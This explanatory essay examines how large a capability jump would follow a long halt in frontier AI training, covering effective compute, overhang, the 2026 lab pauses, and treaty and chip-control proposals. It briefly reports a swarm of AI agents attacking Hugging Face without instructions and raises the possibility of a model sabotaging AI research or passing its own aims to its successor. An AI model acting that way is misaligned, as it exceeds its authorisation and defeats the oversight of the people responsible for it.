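# How large a capability jump would follow a long halt in frontier AI training

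## What a halt stops and what it leaves running

A halt in frontier AI training is a ban or an agreed stop on training runs above some size, during which people may still run existing models. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train them on very large clusters of specialised chips. Supporters of a halt hope to give safety research and law time to catch up. But a halt stops only one of the activities that make models better. Researchers go on finding better ways to train, and factories go on making chips. At the resumption, when large runs are allowed again, the first developer to start one can use the better methods and the additional chips. How far that run would surpass the last one before the halt is disputed.

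### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model a vast amount of text, compares the model's guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Post-training then trains the model further on narrower material, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally produced better models, so limiting the size of training runs slows capability gains.

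A halt in frontier training only partly stops capability growth, because better training algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation. "Algorithms" is used loosely here to cover the design of the network, the choice of data and the rule for adjusting the weights. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs a third of the compute for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. As a simple measure, they use the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They caution that a fuller measure would also account for what models can do with better predictions, and for some improvements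 depending on the scale of the run.

Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains a model, then trains a second one with twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken six times the compute of the first run, so effective compute has risen six-fold. If a regulator had frozen the size of training runs after the first, effective compute would still have tripled. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a compute limit to a limit on how much fuel a car may burn, which holds the car back only until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones after reportedly training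 it with a fraction of their compute.

Capability needs a separate scale from effective compute, because six times the effective compute does not make a model six times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues mention two scales, both of which they regard as flawed. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and the time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Effective compute is the more convenient unit for reasoning about a halt, because one can at least say what goes into it.

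### What continues during a halt

Research on algorithms continues unless the halt forbids it, as some proposals would. People do part of this work, and research agents (AI systems that write code, run experiments and propose improvements) do a growing part. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour and AI capability together improve algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, which then feeds back into research. The model holds training compute fixed for simplicity, but a halt would enforce something close to this.

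A halt would only partly interrupt the loop. Developers could not use their better algorithms to train a new frontier-sized model, so the agents in use would stay near the level of the last models trained before the halt. They might still improve slowly, because each efficiency gain lets a run just under the limit reach a capability that used to require a run above it.

Small experiments also continue during a halt. Researchers usually test a new idea on small models before using it in an expensive run, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often give a large part of their compute to such experiments. A rule against large final runs would not restrict that compute, and it would free the chips that the final runs would have used. Developers could use those chips for more experiments or to run more copies of their research agents. A halt could therefore conceivably increase the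 research effort, meaning the combined input of human researchers, agents and experimental compute.

Whether a halt stops further training of existing models depends on how the limit is written. If the limit counts every operation ever used to train a model, a model already at the limit can receive no more training. If it counts each run separately, a company could keep improving an old model for years through a series of runs that each stay under the limit, and the rule would stop much less than its drafters expected.

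Rodriguez points out that governments could stop the companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, and the public could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as it does today while businesses kept finding new uses for them. That demand gives chipmakers a reason to keep producing, and many of the chips that run existing models can also train a model. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include a loop in which higher economic output pays for more compute. A halt of several years could therefore end with much more hardware available than when it began, even though nobody had bought any of it for training.

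### The jump and the overhang

The jump is the ratio of effective compute in the first large run after the halt to effective compute in the last large run before it. As effective compute is a product, so is the jump:

jump = (efficiency after ÷ efficiency before) × (training compute after ÷ training compute before)

The first bracket is the algorithm factor and the second is the training-compute factor. If algorithms became three times as efficient during the halt and the first run afterwards used twice the compute, the jump would be sixfold. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold overestimate of either one makes the estimated jump ten times too large, even if the other is correct. The training-compute factor depends on more than the supply of chips, since authorities might allow large runs to resume only in stages, or a cautious developer might start with a run no bigger than its last one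 before the halt.

A halt can slow progress and still end in a big jump. Suppose that without a halt a company would have trained three successive models, each with six times the effective compute of the one before, for a 216-fold rise in all. If a halt over the same period ends in a 50-fold jump, the company is still behind where it would have been. But that jump is far larger than any single step on the uninterrupted path, and nobody has had intermediate models to learn from.

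Overhang is the capability that developers could gain quickly if the rules let them, because algorithms or chips improved while the rules restricted training. It builds up during a halt even if no one ever uses it. The jump is the part of the overhang that the first large training run uses. If training resumed without restrictions, one run could use nearly all of it, whereas a limit raised in stages would spread the same overhang over several smaller jumps.

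### The pauses of 2026

No halt has lasted years, but in 2026 two of the leading companies paused their own training for some weeks. Those pauses give some idea of what stops in practice.

OpenAI was the first to pause. In August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. As PYMNTS describes it, this pause did not cover training for research purposes. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, for a few weeks according to Rodriguez, who links the decision to the hacking ability of a new model, Astra. In September OpenAI paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. The company's leaders call this "a real competitive cost" in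 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they don't describe what other research continued. Stopping evaluation goes further than a halt on large training runs, which would still allow existing models to be tested.

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November 2026, is closer to a small-scale halt. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted the time to work on the model's alignment (the match between its behaviour and its developers' intentions) and to guard its weights better against theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay covers that model's pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research and development. Small-scale internal research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期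 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Work on algorithms evidently continues as well. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before building them into training. Advances that pass can accumulate until the January run, creating a very small overhang. If efficiency grew at its average pace since 2019, about two and a half times a year for a 700-fold total gain, it would rise by roughly a tenth in six weeks.

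But Mathur also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. A halt that similarly moved capability researchers to safety work would also slow algorithmic progress and make the jump smaller. A ban on large training runs would not guarantee such moves.

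Outsiders cannot check most of this. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger concedes that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym's (2026) copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. That is speculation, but training does come in stages, and a company that stops one stage can usually find useful work for its chips in another.

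### The leaders' essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay that asks for legislation. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In Part 2 he repeated that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

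One of the principles he proposes for a law, according to Mynavi News' summary, is that a company wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. Such a wait limits research agents but not the size of training runs, so it slows algorithmic progress, which a halt on large runs does not directly affect.

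On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own essay. They want limits on how far future systems may exceed people in intelligence, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text, and is another form of the prediction error that Cunningham and colleagues use to track algorithmic efficiency.

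This makes the OpenAI proposal different in kind from a cap on compute. A cap in FLOP restrains only one factor of effective compute, while a perplexity threshold applies to the combined result of compute and algorithms, so a model made stronger by better algorithms would still reach it. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold also would not prevent an overhang, because algorithms would keep improving and reducing the compute needed to pass it.

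### What decides the size of the jump

Neither company's leaders propose a halt of years, but any such halt would raise their problem on a larger scale. Chip supply sets the ceiling on the training-compute factor, and one can project it, roughly, from what factories will make and power grids can feed. The algorithm factor is harder, and estimates of the jump differ mainly over three questions about it:

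1. How fast do training algorithms improve?
2. How much of that improvement depends on large runs, either because researchers need them to discover what works or because the gains appear only at that size?
3. How much would research agents speed the work up?

Evidence on the last is recent and comes from a period when large runs were still going on. OpenAI says that its agents do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, Rodriguez reports. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI. During a halt, the agents would have to keep up that pace without a stronger model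 taking over the work every few months.

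## The case for a large jump and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

People on opposite sides of the debate about halts expect a long one to end in a large capability jump. Some conclude that governments should avoid long halts, and others that a halt must also restrict research or chipmaking.

### The argument

Research continues during a halt, and algorithms may improve quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

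Chips accumulate as well. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) assumed that the computing power per dollar of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times after twenty.

Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but only a few can run the finished model. A model good enough to do AI research could therefore keep improving algorithms throughout the halt, adding to the pace of progress.

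Nobody can unlearn what the researchers and agents find out. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He thinks they could recover from tampering with chip monitoring and could, with difficulty, bring scattered chips back under control. He rates continued algorithmic progress "Almost Impossible" to reverse. This is a judgement, but an understandable one, because a training method can fit in a short paper or in somebody's head, so inspectors can't find and confiscate it as they could a chip.

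Finally, developers would race to use everything at once, because each would expect its rivals to start the biggest run they could as soon as the law allowed. Belrose also expected that as countries outside the halt caught up, those inside would face political pressure to lift it quickly, and a government in a hurry is unlikely to follow a careful schedule for raising the limit.

A short formula captures most of this. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by *a* each year, and the compute that a developer can put into its first run multiplies by *c*, then after a halt of *T* years

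jump = (a × c)^T

The bottom of Barnett's range puts *a* at 3, and Belrose's doubling time for chips puts *c* at about 1.3 if the developer's budget for the run stays the same. With these values, the jump is about twofold after six months, 16-fold after two years and nearly a thousandfold after five. If agents doubled the speed of research, so that each year brought two years' worth of efficiency gains, the jump after five years would be about 240,000-fold. That last figure is not a forecast, but it shows how heavily the size of the jump depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and on whether that rate would hold through years without a large run.

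### From chips to algorithms

The argument predates today's research agents. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Belrose wrote her essay later that year for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worried about AI risk discuss it. Opponents of a pause were then concerned mainly with hardware. They reasoned that a pause might slow research a little but wouldn't slow chipmaking at all, so the first training run afterwards would use years of hardware gains at once.

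Belrose called this a hardware overhang. She assumed that a real pause would not stop chip development, because people want better GPUs for many other purposes, and that some countries would not take part. She also expected better chips to make existing models more capable during the pause, since cheap computation lets a model try many answers and check its own work.

Over ten years, her assumption about chips gives a factor of 16, while a threefold yearly gain in algorithms gives a factor of 59,000. By this measure, algorithms matter more than chips whenever algorithmic efficiency grows by more than about a third each year, and more recent versions of the argument give algorithms a larger role. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of "a massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" if hardware and algorithms both keep improving through a pause.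 He adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In his more extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware is enough for dangerous models, and after that nobody can govern them.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, warns that an international agreement lasting years could leave a great deal of compute that nobody is using to advance capabilities, which the group calls "dry tinder". If the agreement dissolved, developers could turn all of it to that purpose at once. Unlike Belrose's overhang, which comes from chips getting cheaper, this one would exist even if chips never improved. It is most dangerous when an agreement collapses, because there would be no schedule for releasing the compute. For that reason, the group's longer plan for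 an international deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

### The conclusion that halts should be short

Belrose concluded that governments shouldn't impose a pause. Developers make AI systems safe partly by trial and error. When progress is gradual, each new system is only modestly stronger than the last, so developers can use well-tested models to help align it. A jump removes these intermediate steps. She thought lifting the pause in stages would help but couldn't fully solve the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than if there had never been a pause.

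Her reason for expecting gradual progress without a pause somewhat weakens this case. She argued that capability rises with training compute at sharply diminishing rates. If so, a run after the pause with 16 times the hardware would yield much less than 16 times the capability. But a developer that combined the hardware with years of better algorithms would have much more effective compute, and so more capability, than her hardware figures suggest.

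Bostrom also favours short pauses, though the overhang isn't his main reason. He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, who will keep dying of age and disease in the meantime. In his models, long delays are worthwhile only if the initial risk is very high and safety research moves at a moderate speed, fast enough to make waiting useful but too slow to finish soon. He would move quickly towards a system with general human-level abilities, then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He lists the overhang among 14 ways a pause could backfire, but doesn't quantify it. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His paper is therefore weak evidence that the jump would be large, although it gives independent reasons for keeping a pause short.

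Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, and he thinks any lead is currently a few months. He can also imagine American and Chinese projects agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle. Halts like these would keep both factors of the jump small, because algorithms and chips would have little time to improve. The main doubt is whether a halt imposed by governments would end on time, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

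### The conclusion that research must stop too

Advocates of a strict halt reply that a halt ending in a large overhang was badly designed. If algorithms would keep improving while training is restricted, they argue, the halt should restrict algorithmic research too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, draft a treaty that would do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. They want a halt that could last for decades, because they think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that failure could mean human extinction.

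The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Developers have already completed runs above the proposed limit. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

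Scher and colleagues don't expect fixed limits to hold if research continues. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^22 limit, below which no one needs approval, would match today's 10^24 run after a little over four years. At the top of Barnett's range, a 60-fold fall each year, it would take a little over one year. A single advance could also make the limits ineffective with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that some approach other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might need so little compute that the limits would hardly restrict it.

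Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that advances general capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs the agreement permits use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. That check would catch someone who used a new method during the halt, but not someone who kept it secret until the halt ended.

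The research ban is meant to limit the algorithm factor. The draft does much less to limit the supply of chips, because it lets existing chips keep running approved models and lets factories make more under supervision. Its limits on the compute used in any one training run would work only while they were in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might therefore build dangerous AI quickly. Destroying the chips and factories could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they chose the milder version to balance safety against what governments might accept.

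Barnett himself raises the main doubts about enforcement. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that won't let inspectors into a military data centre may be just as unwilling to open a classified research programme, and they would have to convince their rivals that no such programme existed. If AI systems can do the research, rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective. That doubt has grown since 2025, given how much of the work OpenAI says its agents now do. Interviewing every human expert would reveal little about research that a handful of people had handed to agents.

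Even so, Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He worries about an earlier danger than Belrose does. As training takes less hardware, somebody could build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent it. If he is right, part of the overhang could be used up during the halt, through many small runs instead of one large run at the end.

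### Slowing the research agents

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways of pacing AI development. The proposals start with rules for American companies alone. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so domestic rules could gain about a year at most. An agreement with China could gain years, perhaps decades, and the group thinks broadly similar measures would work under such an agreement.

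It suggests four options, roughly in order of difficulty, and recommends adopting either the compute quotas or the limit on older models, not both.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Effect on the jump | Main doubt about enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Spend all their compute on running models for outside customers | Shrinks the algorithm factor by leaving no compute for experiments or in-house agents | Companies could generate training data in advance, and people would go on making models cheaper to run |
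| Compute quotas | Spend, for example, at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish | Shrinks the algorithm factor by reducing experimental compute | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training some nine months earlier for AI research | Shrinks the algorithm factor by weakening research agents | Auditors must decide which uses of a model count as AI research |
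| Risk ceiling | Keep the assessed risk of existential catastrophe below a limit, for example 1% a month | Could shrink either factor, depending on what assessors found dangerous | Assessors would have to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, under pressure from companies |

None of these options directly limits chip production. The pause and the quotas would push companies to serve more customers, and the revenue could pay for more hardware. The training-compute factor might therefore keep growing while the algorithm factor slowed.

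The nine-month lag most directly affects research agents and is a much stricter version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing on itself. Besides slowing research, it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or pass its own aims on to the next model. In the group's modelling, the lag allows faster progress than the quotas while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are strong. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development may find the lag acceptable, since it would have little effect if they are right.

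In a halt of several years, however, the lag would have no effect after nine months, because even the last models trained before the halt would then be old enough to use for research. When training resumed, the lag would keep the first new model from working on the next one for nine months. That would slow progress after the jump but would not make the jump itself smaller. To restrain agents throughout a long halt, a government would need to set a fixed limit on the capability of models used for research, or ban the use of any AI for it. The group mentions both options, though it thinks a fixed limit would be feasible within one country only if it was fairly high.

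To enforce any of these rules about research use, an auditor would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was conducting or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable with some practice. But the same request to speed up a piece of software could come from an engineer working on a shopping website or from one preparing a training run, and a company under a strict rule would have an incentive to make the two look alike.

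### Removing the chips

In a 2026 article in Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, professors of economics, statistics and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a "hardwired pause". They and several colleagues have worked out the idea in a longer report. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They could still make chips that only run approved models, including some with a particular model's design and weights built into the circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones came into use.

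The proposal takes advantage of a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. Chips built for a single AI model already exist, but they haven't been very attractive to buy because developers replace their models so often. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

The hardwired pause would mainly shrink the training-compute factor. After some years, few chips capable of a frontier run would remain, and a developer might have to wait for factories to make more. The algorithm factor would probably shrink too, though this argument isn't in the article. Research agents could still run on the new chips, but they and their human colleagues would have far fewer chips for training small models and testing ideas. The exception would be the article's "scientific preserves",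 where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work under international supervision.

Enforcement would require a fairly complete census of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories. According to the paper, training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to conceal. The paper also acknowledges that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, and that the pause could last a decade or more depending on how fast that happens. Suppose the training run takes 300,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year. The same run would take about 1,200 chips after five years and about five after ten. A decade-long pause is therefore plausible only if algorithmic progress slows a great deal. Taking away the chips that researchers use for experiments might slow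 it that much. If it didn't, the hardwired pause would also need restrictions on research, which would be difficult to enforce.

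## The case for a small or slow jump

Several writers doubt a premise of the arguments for a large jump, that on the day a halt ended, a developer could use nearly everything researchers and chipmakers had produced during it. They expect a halt to slow the supply of new methods and chips, and developers to need time to turn whatever did accumulate into a working model. Some add that governments rarely lift a ban all at once.

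### Snapping back or resuming

*Cruxes for overhang*, written by Zach Stein-Perlman and published in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, compares two simplified models of what happens when a leading company stops doing bigger training runs and later starts again. In the snap-back model, the company returns to an underlying curve of progress once it can train freely. In the resume model, progress continues at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year halt leaves capabilities three years behind for good.

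The two models give very different jumps. The company in the earlier example missed three sixfold steps, so its first run after the halt would be 216 times as large as its last one if progress returns to its earlier trend, but six times as large if progress resumes from where it stopped.

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle, but I don't know where". His simplest reason for rejecting a full return to the curve is that developers learn by doing. He argues that a 10^28 FLOP training run would go better if the company had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, though he can't tell how much better.

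His other reason is that AI progress feeds on itself. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and generate data, such as records of how people use a chatbot. Frightening capabilities might turn the public or governments against AI, but he thinks the feedbacks on balance help progress. A company that went without them during the halt would come out of it below the old curve.

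A developer's losses would depend on what the halt covers. If existing models stay in use, the company keeps its customers, revenue and user data, and loses only the growth that better models would have brought. Only experience with larger training runs would be unavailable to everyone.

Investment might suffer more than revenue. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) describes a blogger's model of a pause from 2028 to 2030. With its median assumptions, the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by about 28% at once and is still about 18% down after a year. Even a much smaller fall would make it harder to finance data centres. The blogger also assumes that regulation would hold progress after the pause to half its unrestricted rate, with alternative settings of 75% and 30%, but did not derive these rates from evidence.

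A comment under *AI pause will likely backfire* describes the middle position, in which progress may "gradually partially catch up" with the old trend after a halt. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the final, most dangerous stretch of development would be shorter than without the halt.

### Overhang in other technologies

Stein-Perlman doubted that good historical analogues existed. Jeffrey Heninger looked for some in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023). He wanted technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI does on chips, and whose progress had stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while the input kept improving. On a graph, an overhang would appear as a steady trend, then a flat stretch, then a burst of growth back to the trend.

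He searched the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress. In all, he looked at several hundred graphs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. During the Second World War, industry turned to other work and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed.

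Heninger adds that even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and that someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more. This makes the case less reassuring, because AI companies have far more money and far stronger reasons to hurry, so they would probably exploit an overhang faster than the builders of record cars did.

Optical cables and particle accelerators appear to fit the pattern, but he sets them aside because their flat stretches came from technical difficulties, not an outside interruption. Most generations of optical cable needed one significant change, but one generation needed three at once, and it arrived late and brought unusually rapid growth. This is still suggestive, because the first training run after a halt would also introduce many changes at once.

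He looked for an overhang after Prohibition. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries went on brewing and distilling. He couldn't find comparable figures for production costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but the country was also in the Depression.

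Nuclear power provides a different kind of evidence. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised their cost. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut prices tenfold, back to the 1960s level. Nobody claims that reactors would become a million times cheaper, which is roughly where the old trend would have led by now. One reader replied that the cost of materials rules out a millionfold drop. They expected growth to be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster later.

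After publishing the survey, Heninger examined a case that another reader had proposed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the great powers from building battleships until it lapsed in 1936. The United States then built warships at an enormous rate during the Second World War, and by the reader's weighted count its aircraft carrier strength rose about eightfold. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable. They mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and active ships with those in reserve, and in places they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also concluded that a navy's size mostly reflects how much its government chooses to spend in response to events abroad.

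None of this changed his view that overhang is uncommon. He thinks AI progress after a ban would most likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all, but that an overhang is plausible enough to worry about.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the several hundred graphs could not have shown an overhang, even if halts do cause overhangs, because few technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then restarted with better inputs. Only a handful of cases are relevant evidence, and one of them partly fits.

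Even in those cases, work on the technology itself mostly stopped, and nobody spent the war designing better record cars. One reader argued that this explains the results, because little effort goes in while development is stopped, and progress afterwards is proportional to the new effort, apart from some steps that nobody can hurry. During a halt on large training runs, by contrast, researchers and their agents would keep working. The naval case is closer, because designers kept improving aircraft while the treaty limited ships, and those aircraft made carriers the most important ships of the Pacific war. But the main reason for building so many carriers was the war, not the end of the treaty.

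A commenter on the AI Impacts blog made a related objection, that most technologies progress only as fast as research on them, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier training stops.

Heninger had anticipated part of this. Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines improved regardless. AI companies are among the largest buyers of GPUs and the only buyers of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so a halt would slow chip improvement too. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the demand comes from the companies that the halt would restrict. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May, and that frontier developers used less than half of that capacity. Epoch calls these estimates tentative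 and expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's share to grow quickly, so the reply may grow stronger.

### Less of everything

*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay from August 2023, extends the point about chips to nearly every input. It argues that if governments paused large runs, investment in better chips, factories, infrastructure and research would fall, and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these can hold progress back, and many depend on others being in place first, since a company cannot train on a cluster that nobody has built or run a factory without trained staff. Large parts of the overhang might therefore take almost as long to work through after a halt as they would have without one.

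Suppose that without a halt, safety researchers would have about two years to study the increasingly powerful models that come just before superintelligence. According to the essay, an overhang would shorten that period only if developers used it up within months, or a year at most. If they took two years or more, researchers would lose none of that time and would gain the length of the halt.

One commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Chips would improve fourfold in each of three generations, or 64-fold overall. Algorithms would improve at least as much, for a combined gain of at least 4,096-fold. If companies were also willing to double their spending on the largest run each year, the total gain would be about 32,000-fold.

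The chip figure is much too high. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, as *AI pause will likely backfire* assumed, chips improve only 2.3-fold in three years and the total falls to about 1,200. The figure for algorithms needs no such correction, since 64-fold in three years is fourfold a year, near the bottom of the range Barnett cites. The essay attacked the assumption about spending, questioning whether companies would keep raising their budgets smoothly through a pause of, say, ten years.

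Other commenters pointed out that the predicted effects would be slow to appear. Chipmakers plan years ahead, so cuts to their research would take a few years to matter, and students would avoid the field only if they expected a long halt. Meanwhile, demand for running existing models would keep growing. A halt of two or three years might therefore end before the supply of chips or people had changed much.

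The most important reply distinguished between two kinds of halt. The commenter conceded that the author would be right if governments stopped all AI research, because only hardware would improve much. But the commenter argued that a ban on only the largest training runs would leave about "90% of the problem", because algorithms and chips would improve almost as fast as before. The commenter added that a halt would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders' knowledge, which would give them a new reason to invest before the restart. The 90% is a guess, but the distinction is sound. Most of the author's argument is about a broad fall in activity, which a narrow halt might not cause.

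### From small experiments to a large run

Even if research continues during a halt, the measured efficiency gains may overstate the algorithm factor of the jump. Stein-Perlman notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. Researchers who spent the halt running small experiments would miss these, and some methods they found might fail in a large run.

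A reader of Stein-Perlman's post raised the opposite possibility. The reader suggested that companies expecting more compute every year have little reason to pursue difficult efficiency gains, but a limit would force them to look for these, and some of what they found might also work at large scale. Stein-Perlman was sceptical because he doubted that companies were neglecting such gains. Neither had data, and both said they were unsure.

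Developers would also have to relearn how to do a large run. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported a common view that AI companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big model, so a six-month pause would stop very little. OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5, released in 2025, about two years before the training run, according to ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a software company's summary of a conversation with the model's engineers.

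*GPT 4.5*, a collection of annotated quotations from the same conversation, describes some of the work that filled the time. No single cluster was big enough, so the engineers had to train across several, which meant changing the software they had used for GPT-4. They did "a number of very large de-risking runs" beforehand. The real run initially performed well below expectations, and its estimated time to completion was around two years until fixes reduced it. The engineers also investigated a fault that crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps.

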